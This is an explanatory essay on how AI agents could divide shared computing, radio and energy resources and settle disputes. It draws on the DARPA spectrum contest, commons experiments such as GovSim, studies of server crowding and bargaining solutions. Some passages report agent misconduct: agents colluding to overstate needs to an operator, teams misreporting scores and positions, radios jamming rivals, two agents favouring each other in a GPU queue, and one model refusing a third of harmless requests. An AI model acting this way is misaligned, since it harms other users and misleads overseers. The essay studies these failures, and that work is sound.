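# How AI systems could govern shared infrastructure and settle their own disputes

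## What AI systems share and what it means for them to govern it

Self-governance among AI systems means that several systems that depend on the same resource divide it, hold one another to the division and deal with their disagreements without a person deciding each case. The systems are agents, meaning they choose and carry out actions towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent built on a large language model as running a loop in which it plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. An agent usually works for a person or an organisation, called its principal. Two agents with different principals can have compatible goals and still get in each other's way if both need the same machine at the same time.

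Computing capacity is the clearest example of a resource that AI agents share. When agents from two firms submit jobs to the same cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) and memory runs short, one agent's job pushes out the other's. On a shared radio channel, both users can lose. In *SC2 CIL*, Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues tested pairs of radios and found that when two transmitters used the same channel at once, their receivers decoded less than 1% of the packets. When several buildings share a battery as an electricity reserve, the agent that runs one building's heating can drain it before the others need it. Several agents may also use one prepaid account to access a company's software through a programming interface (API), and a long search by one can use up the credits another needs.

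Economists call such a thing a common-pool resource. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the usual definition: it is difficult to keep users out, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. The first condition fits some of these cases better than others. A fence doesn't stop radio waves, but the owner of a cluster or an account can easily shut out strangers with a password. The the harder problem there is managing users who already have access, because the owner cannot easily remove them. The cases also differ in how much is lost when agents compete. When one agent wastes a credit, the others lose one credit. When agents compete for spectrum or processors, they cause congestion, which wastes some of the capacity they all want.

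### Two agents and a cluster

Suppose two agents, A and B, have different owners and share a cluster with 100 GPU-hours a day. A can use all 100 hours, while B has work for at most 40. Without an agreement, their jobs repeatedly collide and restart, so A gets 20 useful hours, B gets 10, and the other 70 are wasted. The pair 20 and 10 is the breakdown, meaning what each agent gets if they reach no agreement or if their agreement collapses. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point.

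Suppose the owners have settled on 70 hours for A and 30 for B. Each agent has two strategies. It can keep to its share and pause when jobs collide, or it can take what it can and never pause. The table gives the payoffs in useful GPU-hours. The bottom right-hand cell is the breakdown. The figures in the two cells where only one agent shows restraint are invented, based on the assumption that an agent that pauses loses out to one that doesn't.

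| | B keeps to its share | B takes what it can |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its share** | A 70, B 30 | A 15, B 40 |
| **A takes what it can** | A 85, B 5 | A 20, B 10 |

If B keeps to its share, A gets 85 hours by taking and 70 by keeping. If B takes, A gets 20 by taking and 15 by keeping. A gets more by taking whatever B does, so taking is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, which gets 40 hours rather than 30 if A keeps to its share, and 10 rather than 5 if A takes. So both take, and they end up with 20 and 10 hours. Both taking is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. If only A went back to its share, it would drop from 20 hours to 15. Both agents would do better by keeping to their shares, which would give them 70 and 30 hours, but that is not an equilibrium, because each could gain by taking while the other kept to its share. A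 situation with this structure is called a social dilemma.

The split of 70 and 30 is a placeholder. A's share could be anywhere from 60 to 90, with the remaining 10 to 40 going to B, and every hour would still be used and neither agent would be worse off than in the breakdown. Nothing in the table favors one of these divisions over another, but the choice affects who has a motive to cheat. At 60 and 40, only A would gain by taking more, because B already has all the hours it can use.

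A and B also meet again tomorrow, so the table shows one round of a repeated game. If B responds to a breach by taking what it can from then on, A gains 15 hours once but gets 20 instead of 70 on every later day. Whether this restrains A depends on whether B notices the breach and how much A values those later days.

Some shared resources pose no dilemma. If A could use only 60 hours, the two demands would just fit into 100, and the agents would need little more than a timetable. *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2018), a set of seminar slides on radio networks, makes the same distinction: networks isolated from one another's interference do best by using spectrum greedily, and congestion makes coordination necessary. Demand can change enough within minutes to create or remove congestion.

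### Overuse, and the users who avoided it

Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) predicted the outcome in the bottom right-hand cell. In Garrido-Merchán's retelling, each herder on a shared pasture gets the full benefit of adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so every herder adds animals until the pasture fails. Hardin's readers concluded that only private ownership or outside coercion could save a shared resource.

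Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, answered Hardin with field evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Hardin had modelled open access, a pasture that anyone may enter and no rule protects. Most of the irrigation districts, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests she examined had a defined group of users who made their own rules, and many had lasted for centuries. She drew eight design principles from the cases that lasted, including clear limits on who may use the resource, a say in the rules for the people who live under them, monitoring, penalties that grow with the offence and inexpensive ways to settle conflicts.

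Ostrom's cases show that self-governance can work, but not how often it does. They also concern farmers and fishers who would go on meeting their neighbours for years, whereas A's owner can replace A overnight with a different program that has no history with B. Garrido-Merchán applies Ostrom's principles to data, models and computing power, but in his taxonomy communities of people still govern. Whether software can take the herders' place is a harder question, and it remains open.

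Research on that substitution is called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes, Bachrach and colleagues, 2020) set out its programme, which is to work out what AI systems need in order to find and secure joint gains. The paper groups these needs under understanding (predicting what others want and will do), communication, commitment and institutions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) instead describes three kinds of failure. The first is miscoordination, as when A and B both want to share but pick clashing schedules. The second is conflict, as when they fight over the hours. The third is collusion, in which they cooperate very well at someone else's expense, for instance by jointly overstating their needs so that the cluster's operator buys more machines. A designer who measures only how smoothly the agents get along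 will count collusion as a success.

### Degrees of human absence

"Without a person" can mean three things. In the weakest form, people write the rules and agents apply them. The owners set the split at 70 and 30, the agents schedule their jobs to fit, and an engineer settles any dispute about a job that ran over. In a stronger form, the agents settle disputes too. An adjudicator, either one AI system or a panel of them, reads the logs and decides whether B broke the rule or the cluster's clock was wrong. In the strongest form, the agents also write the rules, so when B's workload shrinks they can change the split or the procedure for changing it.

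An owner gives up different things depending on whether AI systems follow, interpret or make the rules. As long as people write the rules, an owner can read in advance what their system may do and what other systems may do to it. An AI adjudicator that consistently reads a rule oddly has in effect changed it without anyone's consent. An owner whose agent makes rules may not learn the terms until they are already binding.

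The usual reason for accepting governance by AI systems is speed, since a committee cannot meet every few seconds. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020) contrasts radios that rearrange their use of a band within seconds with the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a shared American band where the same adjustment takes a day.

Reid and colleagues base their framework on a separate matter, who owns the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. If A and B had the same owner, it could resolve their conflict by setting two quotas. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can impose a solution alone. In an open environment there is no central authority, and an agent may deal with others whose owners nobody knows. The two scales are independent, since a single firm can let its agents write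 their own rules and a federation can reserve every rule for its human members. Self-governance matters most when ownership is divided, because no single owner can then order all the agents to stop a scramble.

### The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, 2016–2019

The fullest engineering precedent comes from radio. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a three-year contest to develop systems that adapt to a crowded spectrum "collaboratively, rather than competitively" (DARPA, *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*). Regulators today mostly either license a band to one user or leave it open. *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), by Embedded Intelligence Research, criticizes both approaches because licensees rarely use their bands all the time and open bands cannot promise the quality that some services need. The company ran the team Zylinium, which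 came third in the contest.

The matches took place inside Colosseum, an emulator that connected 128 software-defined radios (radios whose signal processing runs as a program) and imitated the way signals spread through real terrain. The first event had 15 radios in three types of network, and DARPA raised this to 50 radios and five types for the second (DARPA, 2017). From then on, a standard match put five teams of ten radios into one band. In one scenario, the radios served squads of soldiers walking through Austin, Texas. They had 20 megahertz of spectrum, and traffic grew in three five-minute stages. Other scenarios added jammers, or an older system with a prior right to the band. The engineers could not intervene. Hill (2018) reported in *Jammers, wildfires and malls* that they had handed in their code several weeks before the qualifying event of December 2018.

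#### What the radios told one another

Each team had one gateway radio, which exchanged messages with the other gateways over a wire, outside the contested spectrum. The messages followed a common format, the CIRN Interaction Language (a CIRN, or collaborative intelligent radio network, was one team's set of radios). DARPA and the competing teams developed the format together, so the agents' human principals wrote this part of the rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*, by Bowyer, Greene and colleagues on the team GatorWings, reports that the messages gave the position of every radio, the frequencies in use and which radios used them, and how many of its delivery targets the team was meeting. Teams also announced the blocks of time and frequency they intended to occupy next.

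DARPA only partly required teams to be honest. It checked their announcements against actual use and allowed a margin of error. In one qualification run, Zylinium's two error rates were 17% and 5%, against limits of 39% and 17%. A team below its target score had to report its true score, but a team at or above the target could simply report the target, so its rivals didn't know how much it had to spare. Some teams also reported wrong positions for their radios, so Zylinium's software treated any distance above five kilometres as five.

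#### How the scoring worked

Each second, a team earned points for every data stream that had met the standards for speed and delay for a set number of seconds in a row. Unusually for a contest, a team's match score for that second equaled its own points only if all five teams had reached their thresholds. Otherwise, every team received the points of the lowest-scoring team for that second.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and five teams have raw scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40. All five get a match score of 40. If the leader gives up channels worth 10 points and this lifts the weakest team to 50, the leader's match score rises from 40 to 80. So when the weakest team was below the threshold, helping it was in the other teams' own interest. Once every team had reached the threshold, a rival's losses didn't affect a team's score unless they took that rival below it. *Deep Learning for Frame Error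 Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), a paper from another competitor, states that no team could win simply by being greedy.

The teams designed their radios around that threshold. Zylinium's network checked the weakest team every second. Once that team passed 75% of the threshold, the network expanded from its neutral 7 megahertz to as much as 17 of the 20 available, and when the team slipped back, the network gave up bandwidth in three-second steps. In its aggressive state, it avoided the channels of struggling teams and ignored requests from teams that were doing well. IEEE Spectrum reported in *With DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Completed, What's the Next Step* that the engineers called this "Hulk Mode" and that GatorWings had a "Competition Mode" for the same purpose. Shea, who co-led GatorWings, lists "channels to jam" among the settings his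 team's radios adjusted.

Teams had previously advanced on their total score, but in the last round of the October 2019 final only a team's rank among the five counted, and nobody could be eliminated. According to Embedded Intelligence Research, a team that jammed everyone else now risked at worst a draw, while a polite team risked a low rank. The company's engineers had noticed late how aggressive the other teams were becoming, and wrote that they had "crafted a samurai sword for what was shaping up to be a gunfight". The radios and the message format had not changed, so the final is good evidence for Shea's summary that "Reward structure drives spectrum sharing behaviors".

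#### What the contest achieved

The cleanest result dates from December 2018. Each team first played with a fixed 5 megahertz of its own to set a baseline. DARPA then removed the partitions, and a team could win only if it and the four other networks in the match all beat their baselines. Six of the fifteen teams managed this within five attempts. The claims about the final were larger. IEEE Spectrum described matches in which five networks together sent 200 or 300% more data than fixed bands permit, and Hill, in *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, described 3.5 times as many signals. IEEE Spectrum's figure covers only some of the matches, so it is better read as a ceiling than an average.

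It is less clear how much of this came from the radios talking to one another. Stojadinovic and colleagues point out that nobody could switch off the common language in Colosseum, so the contest never measured its benefit. They therefore tested it on a small substitute with 32 channels and between 8 and 40 pairs of radios. With announcements switched on, a pair that saw *N* others heading for its channel transmitted with probability 1/(*N*+1). Total throughput rose by between 4 and 12%, with larger gains where spectrum was scarcer. This rule was crude. When two pairs chose the same channel, each transmitted half the time, so exactly one of them got through in only half of the cases, and neither moved to a free channel. Zylinium's radios did move, and when the team tested its software with that feature turned off, it found that having it on gave "a huge performance improvement". The two findings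 are compatible, because the benefit of an announcement depends on what the receiving radio can do with it.

Learning played a smaller part than the publicity suggested. DARPA (2019) said that GatorWings, which won by a single point, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices from the rewards they bring. According to Shea, the opponents' strategies changed so quickly in the last weeks that the learned policy could not keep up, and the team went back to hand-written rules. An agent trained alongside one set of neighbours may need retraining when they update their software.

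The contest stays at the mildest degree on the scale of human absence. People wrote the scoring and the message format, and the radios applied them quickly, across five designs that had almost no information about one another's internal workings. No radio could contest another's report or propose a different threshold. DARPA's scoring system penalised crowding out a weak neighbour by measuring every stream of every team and counting one team's failure as a loss for all five. A cluster shared by A and B has no such system unless somebody builds one. Shea lists incentives and enforcement among the problems still to solve. On a panel after the final, Julius Knapp of the Federal Communications Commission, the American spectrum regulator, added that competing operators might not want to disclose the information such sharing requires.

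## Measuring what the agents do without rules

Before writing any rules, the owners of A and B should let the two agents use the cluster for a few days and record what goes wrong and how much useful work each agent gets done. Different failures need different remedies. A quota, for example, does nothing for agents that are fighting over a setting. The trial also replaces the guessed breakdown of 20 and 10 useful GPU-hours with a measurement, which each owner will need because it will judge every proposed deal against what its agent gets without one.

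Agents that share a resource can fail in three main ways. In depletion, they use a stock faster than it refills, leaving less for all of them later. In congestion, they all choose the same part of the available capacity at the same moment and leave the rest idle. In opposing control, they undo each other's changes to a shared setting. For instance, one agent may raise a radio transmitter's power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy.

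Stopping all the agents for a day is a quick way to tell these failures apart. A reserve they have drained is still low the next morning. Congestion disappears at once, and a contested setting stays wherever the last agent left it. The cluster supplies 100 GPU-hours every day, whatever A and B did the day before, so they cannot deplete it.

| Failure | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
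| Depletion | The stock at the start of each round and the total withdrawn | The most that the stock can replace, and what selfish agents that plan ahead would take |
| Congestion | Work finished and capacity left idle | The best result of independent random choices, and the result of a coordinated split |
| Opposing control | The share of changes that another agent reverses, and how soon | The number of changes each agent makes when it runs alone |

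On the cluster, A and B finish 30 hours of useful work out of a possible 100. Suppose an hour is wasted whenever both agents try to use it. If each agent flipped its own coin every hour to decide whether to use the cluster, exactly one of them would be using it in half of the hours, which gives 50 useful hours. Coin flips could therefore recover 20 of the 70 wasted hours, but recovering the other 50 requires the agents to agree on who uses which hours. The owners would have to build in the coin flips, because each agent gains by submitting more jobs than the coin allows.

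As an example of opposing control, suppose agent A keeps lengthening the cluster's time limit on jobs because its own jobs are long, and agent B keeps shortening it. If each agent changes the limit twice a day when running alone, but they change it forty times a day when running together, most of the extra changes are probably reversals. Both agents may stay within their quotas throughout. They need a rule about who may change the limit and how long a change must stay in place.

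### Depletion

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a test of depletion called GovSim, which many later studies have adapted. Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish one lake. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The program then publishes the catches and the agents discuss them. The fish that remain double in number, up to the 100 tons that the lake can hold. If *h* is the stock at the start of a month and *R* is the total catch, the stock at the start of the next month is

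min(100, 2 × (*h* − *R*)).

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The agents can take half of the stock each month without shrinking it, which in a full lake is 50 tons, or 10 each. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month after catching 160 tons in total. If they had each taken 10 a month for the full twelve months, they would have caught 600 tons.

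The researchers ran fifteen models five times in each of three settings with the same arithmetic (the lake, a pasture and a river that factories pollute). GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for twelve months in 53.3% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4 in 6.7%, while most of the weaker models rarely got past the first month. When the researchers added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit to a settled group of four, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

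To look for a cause, the researchers told the agents that if everyone took more than a stated sustainable amount, the stock would shrink the next month. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reprints this hint. Groups that received it lasted significantly longer, so at least some of the overfishing happened because the agents failed to work out the consequences, not because they were unwilling to hold back. Conversation between the agents also helped, reducing overuse by 21%.

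A designer who wants to know what agents do without rules should leave out both aids, as the version of GovSim in *Theory of Scene* (2026) does. Agents that can talk every month may already have made an informal agreement, and the trial then measures how well that agreement works. (*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) goes further in the other direction and lets the agents write laws.)

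#### An electricity reserve

GovSim leaves open whether agents overuse any stock they are given or only a scarce one. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested this by changing only how fast the stock refills. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user that had a surplus by day and a need at night. After using its own surplus, each was 2.75 kilowatt-hours short per night, so together they needed 11 from a shared reserve. The reserve could hold 60 and started at 30. If it contained *S* and its capacity was *K*, it grew each day by

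*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*),

where *r* is a rate that the researchers chose. Growth is zero when the reserve is empty or full. It is highest when the reserve is half full, at *rK*/4. The researchers set *r* so that this peak was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round. Demand stayed at 11, so the reserve could not replace everything the agents wanted in the last two conditions.

Each agent saw the state of the reserve and the expected inflow, but could not talk to the others or see what they took. Its instructions were to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. The instructions also warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future capacity, but did not say that a run had 24 rounds.

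The researchers measured a "reserve gap", which is the average shortfall below the half-full level as a proportion of that level. A gap of zero means the reserve never ended a night below half full. A reserve that ended every night a quarter full would have a gap of 0.5. The table gives the average over ten runs. Its last two columns are calculations of what four selfish users would do, depending on how much they care about later rounds.

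| Demand divided by peak growth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish and patient | Selfish and impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.000 | 0.356 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.000 | 0.582 |

The agents drained the reserve only when it could not refill as fast as they drew from it. At the highest scarcity, it was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents themselves bore the consequences, since at least 93% of the electricity they had to draw from the public grid came in the second half of the run. They could have avoided this with small cuts. Demand exceeded the reserve's peak growth by 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round, so each agent needed to cut roughly half a kilowatt-hour from a nightly demand of 10.

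The two columns of calculations separate the effects of selfishness and short-sightedness. The patient users discount later service by a factor of 0.95 per round, so service ten rounds ahead counts for 60% as much as service now. They preserve the reserve even though each cares only about itself. The impatient users have a factor of 0.90, so the same service counts for only 35% as much, and they drain the reserve almost exactly as Grok did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim that the models discount the future in this way, because poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate would all look the same in the results.

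Telling the models to reason at greater length helped Gemini, whose gap at the highest scarcity fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but not GPT or Grok. The setup limits how widely the result applies, since all four agents in a run were copies of the same model, the calculated users could only follow fixed policies, and a real battery doesn't recharge fastest when it is half full. A designer can still easily reuse the setup by running the same agents with the stock refilling faster and slower than they need, and checking whether the trouble starts when demand overtakes supply.

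#### From four agents to hundreds

Trials with four or five agents may also overstate how well agents behave. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256 by asking the model for a strategy once instead of consulting it in every round. The model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, and the programs played against one another for 20 rounds. For each of three games, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies each. This method also lets an owner read and test the program before releasing it.

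One of the games is a commons. Each of *n* agents takes either a full share of the stock, *S*/*n*, or half of that, and it sees only how many agents held back in the previous round. If *c* of them hold back, the amount left is *L* = *S* × *c*/(2*n*). With a capacity of *k*, it then grows to

*L* + 2*L* × (1 − *L*/*k*),

or to *k* if that is smaller. When everyone holds back, a full stock drops to half and recovers completely. When only half of the agents hold back, it drops to a quarter and recovers to 62.5%. When nobody does, it is gone after one round.

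The researchers then simulated 512 users who compared results with one another and tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever had done better. They scored the outcome on a scale from the worst possible total harvest (0%) to the best (100%). After 2,000 generations of copying, populations that played in groups of four scored 91%, and 56% of their users had a collective attitude. Populations that played in groups of 64 scored 15%, and 19% of their users had a collective attitude.

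Chance explains much of the difference between small and large groups. If half of all users are restrained, about one in sixteen groups of four contains only restrained users, and such a group does so well that others copy its members. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish users, who exploit the restrained ones. Large groups can do badly even without selfish agents. Gemini's collective strategies scored only about 50% in groups of 64, while those of Claude and GPT did well at every size.

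Willis and colleagues present these results as indications of risk rather than forecasts. Their agents have only two actions and cannot talk to each other, and the agents' users care only about payoffs. The outcome also varied with how strongly users favoured successful setups, although large groups remained riskier. The owner of the cluster therefore cannot use a trial with A and B to predict what will happen after sixty more agents have joined.

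### Congestion

Agents can waste a resource that never runs down. As Willis and colleagues mention, AI crawlers searching for training data have knocked out small code-hosting websites by arriving in large numbers at once. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied this kind of failure with two simulated servers. Sixteen agents each had one job and four rounds to complete it. In each round, an agent could send its job to the large server, send it to the small one or wait. The large server could process six jobs a round and the small one two. When too many jobs arrived at a server, a lottery decided which ones got in, and the rest had to try again.

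The large server was down for the first two rounds. The status report ran two rounds late, so it still listed the server as down after it had recovered. The first obstacle was therefore a lack of information. In one version of the test, GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9% of deadlines. Adding 69 words to explain that the server might come back cut this to 6.8%.

They then examined what happens once everyone knows that it is back. They scripted the early rounds so that nine jobs remained for the last one, and showed every agent a record of a job that the large server had just completed. If *m* agents choose the large server and *b* the small one, the number of jobs finished is

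min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

If all nine agents choose the large server, six jobs get done and the small server sits idle. If seven choose the large server and two the small one, eight get done, which is the maximum. If the agents cannot coordinate, the best they can do is to each pick the large server at random with a probability of about 0.74, which finishes 7.40 jobs on average. This is below eight because nine independent choices produce a split that completes eight jobs only about half of the time.

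Four of the five models did no better than the worst of these figures. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to the large server and finished between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread its jobs but favoured the small server, and finished 4.88.

An agent that joins eight others on the large server has a six-in-nine chance of getting in, but it would be certain of a place on the small server. Moving would help both the agent and the group, so greed doesn't explain the crowding. In the dilemma between A and B, by contrast, holding back helps the group but hurts the agent that does it.

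#### Why better information did not help

All nine agents received the same text, and copies of a language model have the same probabilities of responding to a given text in each possible way. A text that makes one agent likely to choose the large server therefore makes all nine likely to choose it. Adding a fact to the text may change these probabilities, but it changes them for every agent. This doesn't require the agents to imitate each other, and in this experiment they couldn't, because they chose simultaneously. To check this explanation, Ezaki and colleagues estimated each model's probabilities from some of the groups, then predicted the results of a further group by treating its choices as independent draws. Where the choices varied at all, their predictions of the average number of finished jobs were off by only 0.056.

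When the researchers tried the obvious remedy of telling the agents how many competitors they had, Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose the large server every time. GPT-6 Luna chose it more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another.

Telling agents how busy each server was can even cause them to crowd onto the same one. In a version where both servers worked throughout, the researchers showed GPT-6 Luna's agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All sixteen agents went to the large server, which accepted six. The ten it turned away all switched to the small server, which accepted two, and the remaining eight all went back to the large one. This happened in all twelve groups. When the researchers hid the figures, the agents finished sooner.

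#### Private numbers

If identical inputs cause the crowding, different inputs might prevent it. Each agent received a random number between 0 and 1 with no explanation of its purpose. The number of finished jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.38 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.88 to 7.42 for Gemini. Sol had apparently made up its own rule. In a separate run, it never chose the small server when its number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher.

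A further test confirmed that the numbers help only when the agents in a group have different ones. The researchers showed each of 24 numbers to nine agents, first arranged so that all nine members of a group had the same number, and then so that all nine had different numbers. Sol's agents chose the large server about equally often in both arrangements (160 and 158 times out of 216). Its groups finished 7.25 jobs with different numbers and 5.12 with a common number. The second figure is lower than with no number at all, because whole groups moved to the small server together.

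The numbers did not help other models. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored them, GPT-6 Luna hardly reacted to them, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the requests that contained one. Haiku spread its jobs only after the researchers added an explicit rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to the small server and left the others free to choose. The rule raised Haiku's result from 6.00 to 7.33. It lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because about half of the agents that were free to choose also went to the small server.

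When the rule also told the remaining agents to use the large server, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varies from group to group. The agents can finish eight every time only if someone or something assigns the places.

A designer can't tell in advance whether a given model will use a random number, so they have to test it. The same model may also behave differently later. Under identical conditions, the share of Luna's agents that chose the large server without seeing the success record ranged from 27% to 52% across batches of runs. Every group in the experiment also consisted of copies of one model. A and B have different owners and perhaps different models, which should make them less alike, but two owners who buy from the same supplier may unknowingly get agents that choose alike.

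Crowding is harmless where there is room for it. Let *n* be the number of waiting jobs, *h* the number of rounds left, and *a* and *b* the capacities of the two servers. If every agent chooses the server with capacity *a*, the number of jobs lost is

min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*).

With nine jobs, one round and server capacities of six and two, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with a second round, the loss is zero. Haiku's agents all chose the large server in each of these cases, and their losses matched the formula exactly. An operator who raised an alarm whenever all the agents made the same choice would therefore get many false alarms.

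### Do more capable agents do worse?

Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, has argued that more sophisticated agents can make overload worse. His experiments use a version of the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too full. In each round, *N* agents decide separately whether to request one unit of a resource that has *C* units. If no more than *C* agents ask, those that asked gain a point and the others lose one. If more ask, the system is overloaded, and those that asked lose a point while the others gain one.

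In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents played 500 rounds at each level of capacity. They ran on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, old and very small models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next digit in a list of recent attendance figures, without reasoning about the game, and ordinary code turned the prediction into the odds of making a request. Johnson added sophistication in stages: different models in place of identical ones, a learning rule that adjusted how far an agent followed its model, and a program that sorted agents into groups. The setups with these additions had the least overload when there was capacity for more than about half of the agents, but the simplest setup did best when there was less.

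Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations "should run identical cheap firmware". The experiment does not support this. For the simplest level, he calculated, without running any language models, what would happen if each agent flipped a coin weighted to *C*/*N*, so that average demand equals capacity. Setting that weight requires the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the agents at the other levels knew. No stage replaced a weak model with a capable one either, so the experiment doesn't test whether capability does harm. It does show that a well-calibrated coin is hard to beat when capacity is scarce.

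*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), a companion study, compares weaker and stronger models in 43 experiments with three or four agents. With four agents and two units, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). If each agent decided by flipping a fair coin, the system would be overloaded in 31.25% of rounds, because three or four of the coins come up heads in 5 of the 16 possible cases.

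The researchers explain the excess by correlation. If each agent asks with probability *p* and any two agents' choices have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

For four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of total demand is two and a half times as high as for independent agents, so demand exceeds capacity more often. But correlation alone cannot account for an overload rate of 72.5%. An overload takes at least three requests, so if average demand matched the capacity of two, even the most unfavourable pattern would produce an overload in only two thirds of rounds. The larger models must also have been making requests too often.

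Mori and Johnson warn that their runs differed in personality prompts and in how they added randomness, as well as in model size. With three agents and one unit, groups prompted to be "optimists" overloaded the system in 89% of rounds and groups prompted to be cautious did so in 25%, a far wider gap than the one between large and small models. Another of the study's findings is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. At that rate, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in more than half of all rounds. But of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four agents, 19 fell into a category whose members did so in about a fifth of rounds on average.

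The claim that more capable agents do worse under scarcity rests on one small and poorly controlled comparison, and other experiments gave mixed results. In GovSim, the larger models of 2024 lasted longest. More reasoning reduced the depletion of the electricity reserve for one model out of three. On the two servers, crowding was just as bad among the models that reasoned more, but one of them, Sol, was also one of the two models that made good use of a private number. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that an owner can't count on a better model to solve the problem.

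Overload is also an incomplete measure, because agents can avoid it by not using the resource. In the study by Mori and Johnson, a quarter of the agents asked so rarely that their longest stretch without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. An operator who watched only for overload would not notice them. Figures for total use don't show who is getting the resource either. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that competed for cheap GPU time and could pay a fee to move up the queue. In some runs, two agents repeatedly let each other go first and kept the rest waiting, although nobody had told them to cooperate. The machines may be fully busy while this happens. For A and B, the trial log should therefore record each agent's useful hours and longest wait as well as the total.

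## Bargaining over who gets how much

After the trial, the owners of A and B know their breakdown, which in the running example is 20 and 10 useful GPU-hours a day. They still have to choose among the splits that give A between 60 and 90 of the 100 hours and B the rest. All of these splits are efficient (or Pareto-optimal), meaning that neither agent can get more unless the other gets less. Economists call this choice a bargaining problem, because both owners prefer any of these splits to the breakdown, but A's owner would like 90 hours and B's owner would like 40.

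### Two rules for dividing the hours

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950: choose the split that makes the product of the two parties' gains over the breakdown as large as possible. If A gets *x* hours and B gets *y*, and the breakdown gives them *a* and *b*, the rule maximises

(*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *b*).

If A gets 70 hours and B gets 30, their gains are 50 and 20, and the product is 1,000. If they get 60 and 40, their gains are 40 and 30, and the product is 1,200. Equal gains would require a split of 55 and 45, but B can't use more than 40 hours. Nash's solution for the cluster is therefore 60 and 40.

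Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, which takes account of the best result each party could hope for. A could hope for 90 hours, since B would refuse fewer than 10, and B could hope for 40. Call these best cases *M* and *N*. The rule picks the efficient split at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(*x* − *a*) / (*M* − *a*) = (*y* − *b*) / (*N* − *b*).

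A's largest possible gain is 70 hours and B's is 30, for a total of 100. An agreement adds only 70 hours to what the agents already get, so each receives 70% of its largest gain. A gains 49 hours and B gains 21, bringing their totals to 69 and 31 hours.

Owners who choose this rule have to define the best case carefully. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a version in which a party's best case is the most it could get from any joint behaviour, even behaviour the other party would refuse. A's best case would then be 100 hours, and the split would be 71 and 29.

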